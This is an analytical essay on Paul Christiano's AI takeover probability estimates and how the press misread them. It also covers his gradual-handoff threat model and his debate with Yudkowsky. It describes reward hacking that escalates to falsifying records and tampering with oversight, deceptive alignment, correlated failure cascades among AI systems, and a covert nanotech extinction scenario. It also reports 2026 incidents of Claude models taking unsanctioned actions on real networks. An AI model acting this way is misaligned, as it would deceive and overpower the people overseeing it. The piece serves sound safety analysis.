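# Paul Christiano's 2023 Bankless Interview: The Odds of AI Takeover and How a Gradual Handoff Could Fail

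## The interview and what its probabilities mean

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems try to do what their developers or users want. In April 2023 he gave a two-hour interview to Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, and estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He also mentioned a "50/50" chance of "doom". The press reported both numbers and often conflated them, although they are estimates of different things.

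Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He left in 2021 because he wanted to do more theoretical work and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it, according to Bove's (2023) Fortune article, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. By 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit.

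The hosts of Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, came to the subject more or less by accident. They had invited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, and planned to steer the talk towards crypto. Yudkowsky told them that AI was going to kill everyone. Adams said on a later episode that the rest of the agenda then seemed "meaningless and unimportant", and that they went looking for someone with another interpretation. They first found Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who argued that Yudkowsky's scenario relies on a series of assumptions that are each somewhat unlikely. Christiano was the third guest. Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* introduced him to subscribers as the leading person working on an actual solution.

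Bankless released *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023) to subscribers on 22 April and on its public feed on 24 April. The episode had a blunter title on YouTube, *How We Prevent the AI's from Killing us with Paul Christiano*, according to the show notes to Bankless' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy*. The chapter called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" lasts about two minutes. Most of the second hour is about possible solutions, which got almost none of the press attention.

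### Alignment, takeover and doom

Christiano uses "alignment" narrowly. On the research podcast AXRP in 2021, he called it "intent alignment", meaning that the AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". By this definition, an aligned system can still make mistakes, and even a very capable system can be badly misaligned.

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people die. Christiano gave a similar description in a 2026 lecture, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*. In his description, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", as people do today, and anybody who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

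Much of the difficulty in interpreting the Bankless figures comes from the word "doom," which has no agreed definition. People use it to mean an AI takeover, mass death, or a future that has gone permanently wrong with most people still alive.

### Two figures, many headlines

Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) quotes the exchange most fully. The hosts asked about a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario". Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover with "many [or] most humans dead" at 10–20%, and added that he took it quite seriously.

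Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky, who expects an extremely fast transformation once AI arrives. Christiano imagined something more like a year between AI systems that are "a pretty big deal" and change that keeps accelerating. On that view, he said, many troubles "may feel like AI problems" simply because they come so soon after AI does. This reasoning leads to his second figure, an overall estimate of maybe "a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

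That sentence about things that feel like AI problems suggests that the 50/50 figure covers whatever goes badly wrong in a short and chaotic period, including disasters in which no AI seizes control. A war fought with weapons that AI had helped to invent would presumably count towards the 50/50 but not the 10–20%.

Few readers could have worked this out from the coverage. Business Insider put the 50% in its headline. So did TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, although its article kept the two figures apart and said that Christiano thought the mass-death outcome much less likely. Bove's headline used 10–20%, but the article quoted the "50-50 chance of doom" first and the takeover figure straight after it, without the sentence in between, so the two look like one estimate stated twice. The outlets word the second quotation almost identically (mostly differing by a slash or a hyphen),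 but they order and cut the material differently. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave only the top of the range. Even Hoffman's announcement turned the 10–20% into a chance of misalignment with "a catastrophic outcome for the human race", which could describe many different outcomes.

The coverage also set Christiano against critics who were responding to a different argument. Bove closed by quoting Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who called it "utterly impossible" for AI to develop uncontrollable abilities overnight. But Christiano had said in the interview that the most likely route to human deaths was through AI that people had already deployed everywhere, not AI that came "out of the blue".

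### The numbers in "My views on 'doom'"

Later that month, Christiano published a short post, "My views on 'doom'", on the forum LessWrong. He said in a reply below it that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he quoted on a podcast. The post distinguishes dying from having a bad future, which the word "doom" conflates, and distinguishes an AI takeover from other things that might go wrong around the same time.

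*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that turns the estimates into diagrams, reproduces the whole list. There are three totals, each with its parts:

| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build; 7% from smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
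| Future irreversibly "messed up" within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures |

"Powerful AI" here means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half. The 15% for other failures covers things like a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and humanity "driving ourselves crazy" during very fast technological change.

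The totals overlap, so they can't simply be added. The 22% for takeover already includes the 11% for deaths through takeover, so the last row adds only the other 9% of deaths (22 + 9 + 15 = 46). In about half of the takeover probability (11 of 22 points), most people are dead within ten years. If the 15% for other failures involves no mass death, then the future is ruined but most people are still alive in 26 of the 46 points (11 + 15).

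(The "half" is a little rough. The 11% has a ten-year limit and the 22% has none, so deaths after a late takeover would push the share up. When a reader raised the time limit, Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years anyway, and that his views weren't precise enough for the distinction.)

The post's numbers suggest a way to interpret the podcast's, though Christiano did not spell this out. The "50/50 chance of doom" looks like the post's 46%, rounded, with "doom" meaning a ruined future from any cause. The post has no exact equivalent of the 10–20% chance of a takeover with "many or most" dead. It gives 11% for a takeover that kills most people and 22% for any takeover, and since "many" is looser than "most", the equivalent should lie somewhere between the two. On this reading, the two podcast figures don't conflict, and the outlets that put "50%"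 beside "AI takeover" more than doubled his estimate.

One reader of the diagrams objected to sorting every future into either "good" or "irreversibly messed up". If an immortal dictator ruled with the help of AI for a thousand years and then fell, that future would be neither. The objection seems right, and it means that the remaining 54% is only Christiano's chance of avoiding permanent damage, not his chance that things go well.

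#### Why survival after a takeover is plausible

Many readers found it odd that most people would survive in half of the takeover scenarios. Christiano explained that AI systems might care about humans a small amount. He listed several possible reasons, all of which he found plausible: common-sense morality picked up in training, complicated and messy values, and more exotic reasons such as acausal trade (the idea that agents with no contact can still have grounds to cooperate if they reason about what the other would do). On this view, a small amount of concern could be enough because keeping people alive would take very few of the systems' resources.

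He did not find this very comforting. He wrote that a world run by AI that hardly cares about people is pretty bad for them in expectation. It mattered to him whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but it made little difference to what he chose to work on.

#### What the estimates assume about prevention

All of these estimates already account for people trying to prevent the worst. A commenter who put the chance of disaster above 95% if governance fails asked, in effect, how much those efforts lowered Christiano's estimates. Christiano answered that with no effort at all to avoid takeover, the chance that human-built AI takes over might be 50%, compared with his actual estimate of 15%. If the neglect continued indefinitely, and nothing else went wrong first, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%. He warned that "no effort" is hard to define,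 since even a company that only wants a working product will do some of the relevant research.

The difference between 50% and 95% depends on how hard the technical problem is. Christiano said he had "very little idea" how real a problem takeover would turn out to be, and that no argument had persuaded him it was a very strong default. He didn't know, for example, whether models would learn to behave well in training only to protect other goals. He said readers who were confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures. He was equally unsympathetic to people confident that it would be easy.

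### How much weight such numbers can bear

Christiano asked readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He wrote that they were best guesses, and that he might answer the same question with 50%, 66% or 33% on different days without new evidence. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job. He advised readers not to defer to that estimate, and even less to the others.

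Another researcher in the comments went further. His own rough estimates were close to Christiano's, and he took this as a sign that explicit probabilities carry little information in this area. Two people can give similar percentages while picturing quite different futures.

Christiano mostly agreed. He replied that his view was essentially that takeover is a real possibility and not an exotic one, that a great deal will happen in the ten years after powerful AI arrives, and that the world is fairly robust against extinction but less so against takeover. The numbers only quantify that view. This concedes a lot, but someone who says 22% still denies both that takeover is practically certain and that it is negligible, and in 2023 prominent people disagreed with him in each direction.

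Comparing his estimates with other people's requires the same care. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, collects some well-known ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

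These estimates measure different things, although they look like a cluster around Christiano's 10–20%. The closest match to the extinction figures is his 20% for most humans dead, a weaker condition than extinction that includes deaths without a takeover. Amodei's wording is closer to what Christiano's 46% measures, and by that comparison Christiano was nearly twice as pessimistic. Axios also notes that people inside a laboratory may use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety warning of the kind that would ground an aircraft. Both interpretations seem fair, though even a vague 10% is far more risk than anyone accepts from an aeroplane.

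### Christiano's odds in 2026

After the interview, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and later returned to the Alignment Research Center. On 9 September 2026, he announced in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit board and its Safety and Security Committee. He wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

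He gave two reasons. The first was that AI might soon do all AI research by itself, from several months to several years from then, and each improvement would yield more and better automated researchers. He thought the field could see more algorithmic progress in the six months after that point than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second was that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. A footnote put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

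By November, Christiano's estimates sounded higher. In the Hinton Lectures, a series of three evening talks in Toronto, he spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless development slowed. In an earlier interview on Patel's podcast, he had put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

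It is harder to say whether his estimate of takeover really rose between September and November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of recent mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had affected his thinking, which points to a real increase. But "more like 10% than 1%" is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. The change since 2023 is much clearer. His estimate then was 22% for all of the future. If that total still stood, the 15% from September would put about two thirds of the risk in the next three years.

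Some of the 2026 coverage repeated the mistakes of 2023. Christiano said in Toronto that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" on takeover. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes this condition but opens without it, and says that a coin toss may be the best odds available "over the next year or so". *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) keeps the condition. The lectures also included an estimate of "maybe 20 percent" for the coming year, but it covered anyone whose normal life ends because of misaligned AI, through death, enslavement or collateral damage, so it is broader than takeover.

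Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes another line from Toronto, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. In Wells's subtitle, this became "AI will probably kill most of us". The two claims differ because the most likely of many possible causes can still have a probability well below 50%.

Wilkins also asks why somebody who believes all this would sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano answered in the September statement that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. Speaking to Patel as a private citizen, he asked for more than OpenAI or its rivals had agreed to. He wanted them to stop improving their training algorithms until their security could prevent theft, which he thought would take months and possibly as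 long as a year.

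## How handing work to AI gradually could end in takeover

Christiano thought the most likely way for AI to kill people would begin after "we have deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere", as Bove quotes him. If all those systems were trying to kill us, he added, "they would definitely kill us".

That last remark is about what would happen if the systems tried, so the most important question is why they would. The episode's "AI Takeover" chapter runs a little over three minutes, according to *Interview with Paul Christiano*, a forum post that lists the chapters. Christiano gave a fuller explanation in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk at an alignment workshop two months before the episode.

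The argument has three premises. AI systems will do so much of the world's work that together they could overpower humanity. Training may give them a motive to do so. And they may all act at the same time, leaving none to stop the others.

Christiano didn't think this was the only route to catastrophe, and he put the probability of the outcomes he described in the "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. He said you could remove almost any element of the story and some risk would remain. This makes the story hard to refute, because a critic who disproves one element shows only that the risk is lower.

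### When AI does the work and also checks it

Christiano asked his audience to imagine a world where AI designs and runs factories, warehouses and data centres, writes most code, handles complicated lawsuits, makes most trades and would fight any war. People still act in these fields, but they rely on AI to tell them what is going on and what to do. He didn't know how far away this world was. But if AI's economic impact doubles every year, it grows from billions of dollars to trillions in only ten years.

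People lose track of the details partly because the systems are fast and numerous and have seen far more data about their field than any person has. AI could also take over the job of installing AI systems in businesses, which today usually requires a person to understand the business quite well. An audience member objected to this step, and Christiano agreed that people would understand their systems better if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each one.

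Another listener asked why the loss of understanding mattered. Christiano said it wasn't necessarily bad. He doesn't know how an Amazon warehouse works, but he trusts that somebody has sensible reasons for running it that way, whereas in his scenario no human knows how things work.

People who can't follow an AI system's reasoning have to judge it by doing what it recommends and seeing what happens, much as a breeder selects animals for performance without studying how they make decisions. They also need AI to catch misbehaving AI. Christiano expected AI to do most monitoring, and eventually ordinary law enforcement, because decisions would come too quickly for people and because parties to a conflict often make it confusing on purpose.

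Christiano concluded that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He didn't consider this the controversial part of the talk, since he expects AI to have that much power in good futures too. In those futures, good AI keeps bad AI in check, and people wait to hand over so much power until they are confident that the systems won't use it against them. That confidence might come from research that showed the worry was baseless or fixed a real problem.

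One listener replied that humanity already depends on machines in this way, since a power grid failure would kill a large fraction of people. Christiano found that plausible, but he was talking about AI systems that developers had produced in a similar way, not about every electronic device. In early 2023 he thought people would probably be fine even if every deep-learning system turned on them at once. Another important difference is that a broken grid doesn't resist repair.

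### How training could produce a motive

Christiano gave two possible motives. One comes from reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training measure without doing what people wanted.

A neural network proposes actions. Developers carry some of them out, measure the results and score them by how much they like what they measured. They then adjust the network to propose higher-scoring actions. After enough of this training, the network may in effect compare many possible actions and pick whichever will score highest. Often that is the action people wanted, but because the score depends on a measurement, sometimes the easiest way to get a high score is to corrupt the measurement.

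An AI system can get a score it doesn't deserve in mild or extreme ways, and the more extreme ones defeat more careful inspection. It might flatter the people who judge it, or write code that passes their tests without working properly. It might falsify records, or interfere with the tools people would use to investigate. In the most extreme case, AI systems take control together, leaving nobody able to go back and lower the score.

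Suppose people catch a system in a small deception and give it a low score. Training might teach it not to deceive, or only not to deceive when people are likely to find out. Either lesson would have prevented the deception they caught, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would produce.

An audience member asked why a system would keep moving on to more dangerous behaviour. Christiano didn't think it necessarily would. If people eventually detect and punish the smaller deceptions, those deceptions are mistakes even for a system that aims only to maximise its score. He guessed that systems would make some of these mistakes and then stop, either because they had learned to behave or because they had learned what people notice, and the two might look identical from the outside.

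Deceptive alignment can also lead to takeover. A reward hacker wants the score itself, but a deceptively aligned system has come out of training with some other goal, such as its own survival. It behaves well in training because a bad score would lead to changes that might remove that goal, but it would still prefer to take over if it could.

The longest objection from the audience was that none of this has to happen if the system's goal is not the score. A system could remain uncertain about what people want and treat every signal from them as evidence of what that is. It would then have no reason to tamper with its scores, just as a doctor who wants to know a patient's temperature has no reason to warm the thermometer.

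Christiano said that he couldn't give a satisfying answer on the spot. He was interested in training methods that avoid the problem, but he thought this one depended on what the system initially believes about people's wishes and on its rule for treating observations as evidence. With a bad rule, for example, a system might count approval it had won by flattery as proof that it was doing well. His reply describes how the proposal could fail but doesn't show that it would. He also said that if reward hacking and deceptive alignment were real problems, there would probably be "clear experimental evidence in advance".

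### Why the failures might coincide

A single misbehaving system is manageable in a world full of AI, because other systems would oppose it or report it to people. The danger is correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong at the same time because they share a flaw. This could happen without any change in their goals. Every system behaves well while any takeover attempt would fail, but once takeover becomes possible, they all lose that reason to behave well at the same time.

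Each system's best choice then depends on what the others do, which Christiano compared to a human revolt or coup. There are two equilibria, or self-sustaining states. In one, people are in control, and each system behaves because the others would crush it if it didn't. In the other, people have lost control, and nothing deters any system because each expects the rest to join in. The systems can have the same goals in both states and differ only in what they expect the others to do.

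A war could shift the world from human control to AI control, because people would find it harder to notice and fix problems. A visible loss of control could do the same, since each AI system that misbehaves makes success look more likely to the next. AI systems might also tell each other that it was time to act.

An invented example shows how little it might take (the numbers are an illustration and don't come from Christiano). Imagine 100 AI systems that differ in how much company they need before they join a takeover:

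| Number of systems | When they misbehave |
|---|---|
| 5 | At random, because they are faulty |
| 10 | Once 5 systems are misbehaving |
| 20 | Once 15 are |
| 30 | Once 30 are |
| 35 | Once 60 are |

On an ordinary day, three of the five faulty systems are misbehaving while people repair them, and three is too few for any others to join. Then a war delays repairs, and all five misbehave at once. That is enough for the group of 10 to join, which makes 15 and brings in the group of 20. Now there are 35, enough for the next 30 to join, and the resulting 65 bring in the rest, so all 100 systems are misbehaving.

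If takeover becomes easier, AI systems need fewer others to have joined before they join too. If every threshold in the table drops by two, the ordinary three faults are enough to start a cascade. Christiano made the same point without numbers, saying that human control becomes less stable as it gets easier for AI systems to win together.

But the argument depends heavily on a shared flaw. In the example, the cascade would have stopped at 15 if a different developer had trained the group of 20 without the flaw. So the flaw has to be common among the most capable systems, which is more likely if their developers all use similar training methods.

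When asked whether the AI systems in one country, such as North Korea, might attempt a takeover first, Christiano said he would be surprised by anything so blatant. Systems that wanted something small and immediate, such as control of their own computer for 30 seconds, would fail locally, and he thought those failures could be a great source of evidence. He was more worried about how people would respond. If people only train systems not to repeat the incident, the systems may learn that misbehaviour has to be bigger to succeed.

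### The 2019 version, with a whimper and a bang

Much of this goes back to Christiano's forum post *What failure looks like* (2019), which has two parts.

He called the first "going out with a whimper". Machine learning makes it easier to reach goals that people can measure, which aren't quite the goals they have. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade somebody than to help them work out what is true. As institutions rely more on AI, they drift towards pursuing the measurable goals. The police, for instance, end up creating a false sense of security and hiding their own failures. People correct the measures for a while, until this becomes too complicated for them.

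People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they would be getting richer for a while. Some states might slow the handoff, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. That pressure is a reason to doubt that people will wait until they are ready, as they do in Christiano's good futures.

The second part, "going out with a bang", is closer to the 2023 talk. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because doing so helps it gain influence. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He found it somewhat reassuring that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to fake them. If influence-seeking systems became entrenched, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures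 from which people couldn't recover. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that nothing obeys it.

Wei Dai, a regular commenter on the forum, doubted that any single story could cover most of the risk, and listed five others, including AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane. Christiano replied that he wanted to show what failure looks like under "business as usual", so that readers could separate objections to there being any risk from objections to things that make it worse, such as war or very fast progress. Another commenter complained that the post's wording led people to think there were no robot armies in it, citing a Vox article that summarized the first part as human irrelevance.

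The whimper also resembles "gradual disempowerment", which Kulveit and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. In their account, states and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, this reason weakens, and people can lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Both accounts begin with people handing work and decisions to AI. If AI systems never sought control, the takeover Christiano describes would not happen, but people could still be disempowered in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

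### The three premises in 2026

The handoff is far along in software. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October, although engineers still direct and review the work. The evaluation group METR also looked at how far Anthropic had automated its research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

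Anthropic also relies on AI to watch AI. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. An earlier, smaller search, also by AI agents, had missed one of the four. Hardly any company could pay people to read 9.2 million transcripts, so the result depends on trusting Claude's reports about Claude models. Christiano described this kind of trust, though reviewing transcripts is a long way from running courts and armies.

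The same incidents are some of the best evidence about motives. In those four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

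That diagnosis is closer to reward hacking than to deceptive alignment, and it doesn't mention any desire for power. Christiano took the wider set of incidents more seriously, and wrote in September 2026 that the danger from training for reward was no longer just theoretical. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had been more positive about the models of a year earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most of them "pretty well aligned", but was still very worried about future ones.

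The most relevant finding on deceptive alignment comes from Højmark and Newman (2026) at Apollo Research, a safety lab. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions might change future models through training. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this, and the tests didn't mention training. A system needs to reason this way to protect its goals from training, so one ingredient of deceptive alignment now exists. But the deception is missing, since the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training, which would connect Christiano's two motives more closely than he did in the interview.

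There is much less evidence that failures would coincide. Several Claude models misbehaved in tests built by the same outside company, which suggests a shared flaw. But Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of the 43 British runs, so even copies of one model don't all fail together. These tests can't settle the matter, because Christiano's argument is about what systems do when a joint takeover could succeed, and nobody has observed that.

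METR also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In terms of Christiano's argument, they were much more confident that the systems couldn't yet take over than that the systems wouldn't try if they could. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

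His prediction that a real problem would show up in experiments first looks right so far. He was also gloomy about the response, and said in the talk that people would carry on building language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. They have carried on, but Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the incidents.

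Experiments may become harder to interpret, however. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment tests. OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought its alignment was being tested. A good test result may therefore not show whether a model has learned honesty or concealment.

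Events may also differ from the 2023 story because the automated AI research that Christiano feared in 2026 could arrive before AI runs the factories or the courts. The 2019 post had allowed for this, saying that with fast enough progress the same basic problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world.

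## Where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree

Yudkowsky told Bankless in February 2023, two months before Christiano's episode, that he expected the catastrophe to begin inside a research lab. When the hosts asked who could give them a second opinion, he named Christiano as the person who disagreed with him and "actually holds a coherent technical view".

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats all of humanity put together at every mental task. He compared it to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. People can predict that Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its moves, which would require playing as well as it does. He predicts human extinction in the same way. He argues that as long as people are alive, the system would prefer some other use for their atoms and farmland.

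This assumes that the system doesn't care about people, and Yudkowsky cites evolution as evidence for that. For millions of generations, natural selection optimized our ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet it produced creatures that had no idea what genes were and that now eat ice cream and use condoms. Drives that led to more children in the ancestral environment have different results in a new one. AI developers also optimize from the outside, by adjusting a network until its outputs score well, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why the resulting AI should want what the developers scored it on. He doubted that anyone could get a powerful AI to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect.

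Yudkowsky accepted that an AI's slight concern for people, which Christiano finds plausible, would be enough to save them, but he thought it would be as hard to produce as complete care. He compared it to a computer that usually runs an old operating system and occasionally runs Windows 11. Somebody still has to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if developers have to put the care in deliberately, but it doesn't rule out care that training produces by accident, which is partly what Christiano had in mind.

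In Yudkowsky's scenario, a lab makes a big advance and its AI crosses some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. Improvement then accelerates. Without revealing itself, the system emails instructions to a company that makes proteins to order and pays an unwitting person to mix what arrives in the post. This produces microscopic machines that multiply using air and sunlight, and a few days later everyone dies in the same second. Yudkowsky offered this as a minimum, because a system smarter than he is might think of something better.

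Yudkowsky believed people could solve alignment if they had 50 years and unlimited retries, because science normally works through repeated attempts. In 1955, the founders of AI thought ten researchers could make substantial progress in two months on problems such as understanding language. That progress took about 70 years of failures. With superintelligence, he argued, the first team to be badly wrong would kill everyone. He didn't expect smaller disasters to serve as a warning either, and predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI had killed a million people.

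Yudkowsky said he saw no hopeful outcomes unless he was wrong about something. He added that he was surely mistaken somewhere, but that engineers who make a mistake in their first rocket don't usually find that it flies twice as high on half the fuel. He wouldn't give a date, but said it could take three years or 15, and he didn't see it taking 50 without some huge catastrophe first.

### What they agree on

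Christiano had set out his own position in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which replies to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect ruin. It contains 27 disagreements, but it opens with 19 agreements, including these:

- AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup.
- People may not agree that AI is dangerous until it already is, and may respond uselessly even if they do agree.
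- The change from AI with a large impact to an unrecognizable world will probably take years rather than decades, and might take months.
- Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time.
- No current plan for alignment is likely to work without a lot of revision.

Someone who read only the points of agreement could easily mistake Christiano for Yudkowsky. Christiano even thought the world might go from AI only doing research to "killer robots everywhere" in less than a year.

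### How fast "slow" is

Researchers call the "year's transition" that Christiano described to Bankless a slow takeoff, but it is slow only by comparison with what Yudkowsky expects.

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. If output went from 100 to 200 in four years and then from 200 to 400 in the next year, Christiano would call that slow. If growth stayed near 3% until output doubled in a year, he would call it fast. Yudkowsky forecasts that growth will stay ordinary until everybody dies.

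Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that does something extraordinary, somebody will have built one that does it slightly worse. If the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would already have done it in a month. Small teams sometimes get far ahead, but mostly in fields where few others are trying. AI is so valuable that he expected competing developers to find the easy gains quickly.

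He pictured each doubling in the pace of AI research taking half as long as the one before. If the first took 12 months, the second would take six and the third three. The series 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months, so even this gradual process would become explosive within two years unless something held it back.

Yudkowsky answered "Takeoff speeds" in a long online debate with Christiano in late 2021. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but nothing like 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution didn't optimize chimpanzees to be useful, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky responded that the example still proves a small change in design can produce a huge jump in ability. He also gave the example of nuclear reactors, where the reaction dies away if each round of fission produces 0.999 times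 as many neutrons as the last, but keeps growing if it produces 1.001 times as many.

Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give any warning, because regulation stops people from using many inventions that already exist. A lab might have an AI that could drive cars perfectly, and the world could end while regulators were still considering it. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* similarly objects that growth may visibly accelerate only after people can no longer change the outcome.

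The history of computer Go didn't settle the argument. Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year since 1980. Then DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the trend, but he rechecked the figures and revised this to probably ten, which he admitted was "a lot bigger than 5". He still thought this fitted his view, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did.

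One forum commenter objected to that defence because whether a field looks crowded depends on where you draw its boundary. After any surprise, you can say that the winning technique was a small field of its own. Christiano replied that new approaches usually start out worse than old ones and attract serious money well before overtaking them. He would be surprised if an obscure technology suddenly won at something people cared about a lot. That is a real prediction, although two people could easily disagree about whether it had failed.

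Christiano was never certain of the slow version. In a forum comment from late 2021, he gave 30% to a fast takeoff under the doubling definition and 10–20% to the "crazier world Eliezer imagines". Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) likewise reports about one in three for a fast takeoff. (This 10–20% is about the kind of transition, unlike the 10–20% he gave Bankless. A slow takeoff can end in takeover too.)

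### Whether weak systems can teach anything

In a gradual takeoff, AI that can cause serious trouble arrives before AI that can defeat everyone. Researchers could study the early failures with help from AI. Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research in general, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research.

He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time that failure would be permanent. He denies that nothing can be learned beforehand, and complained that Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as one. (A first parachute jump also has to go right, but you can test the parachute with a sandbag.)

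Yudkowsky thinks the tests will mislead people. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of what it is doing. It expects to be caught if it attacks, so it behaves, and its operators conclude that it is safe. A slightly more capable system can hide everything, so it attacks. He also doubts that institutions learn much from disasters, since he saw hardly any preparation for the next pandemic after Covid killed a million Americans.

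Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance by looking for it in systems that aren't yet dangerous. He also argued that developers keep training their systems as they become more capable, so no system has to make a large jump in capability while relying on old training. Finally, he said that a system that hid its abilities would do badly in training, which rewards impressive work. This last reply is limited, because a system can demonstrate its abilities and still hide what it intends to do with them.

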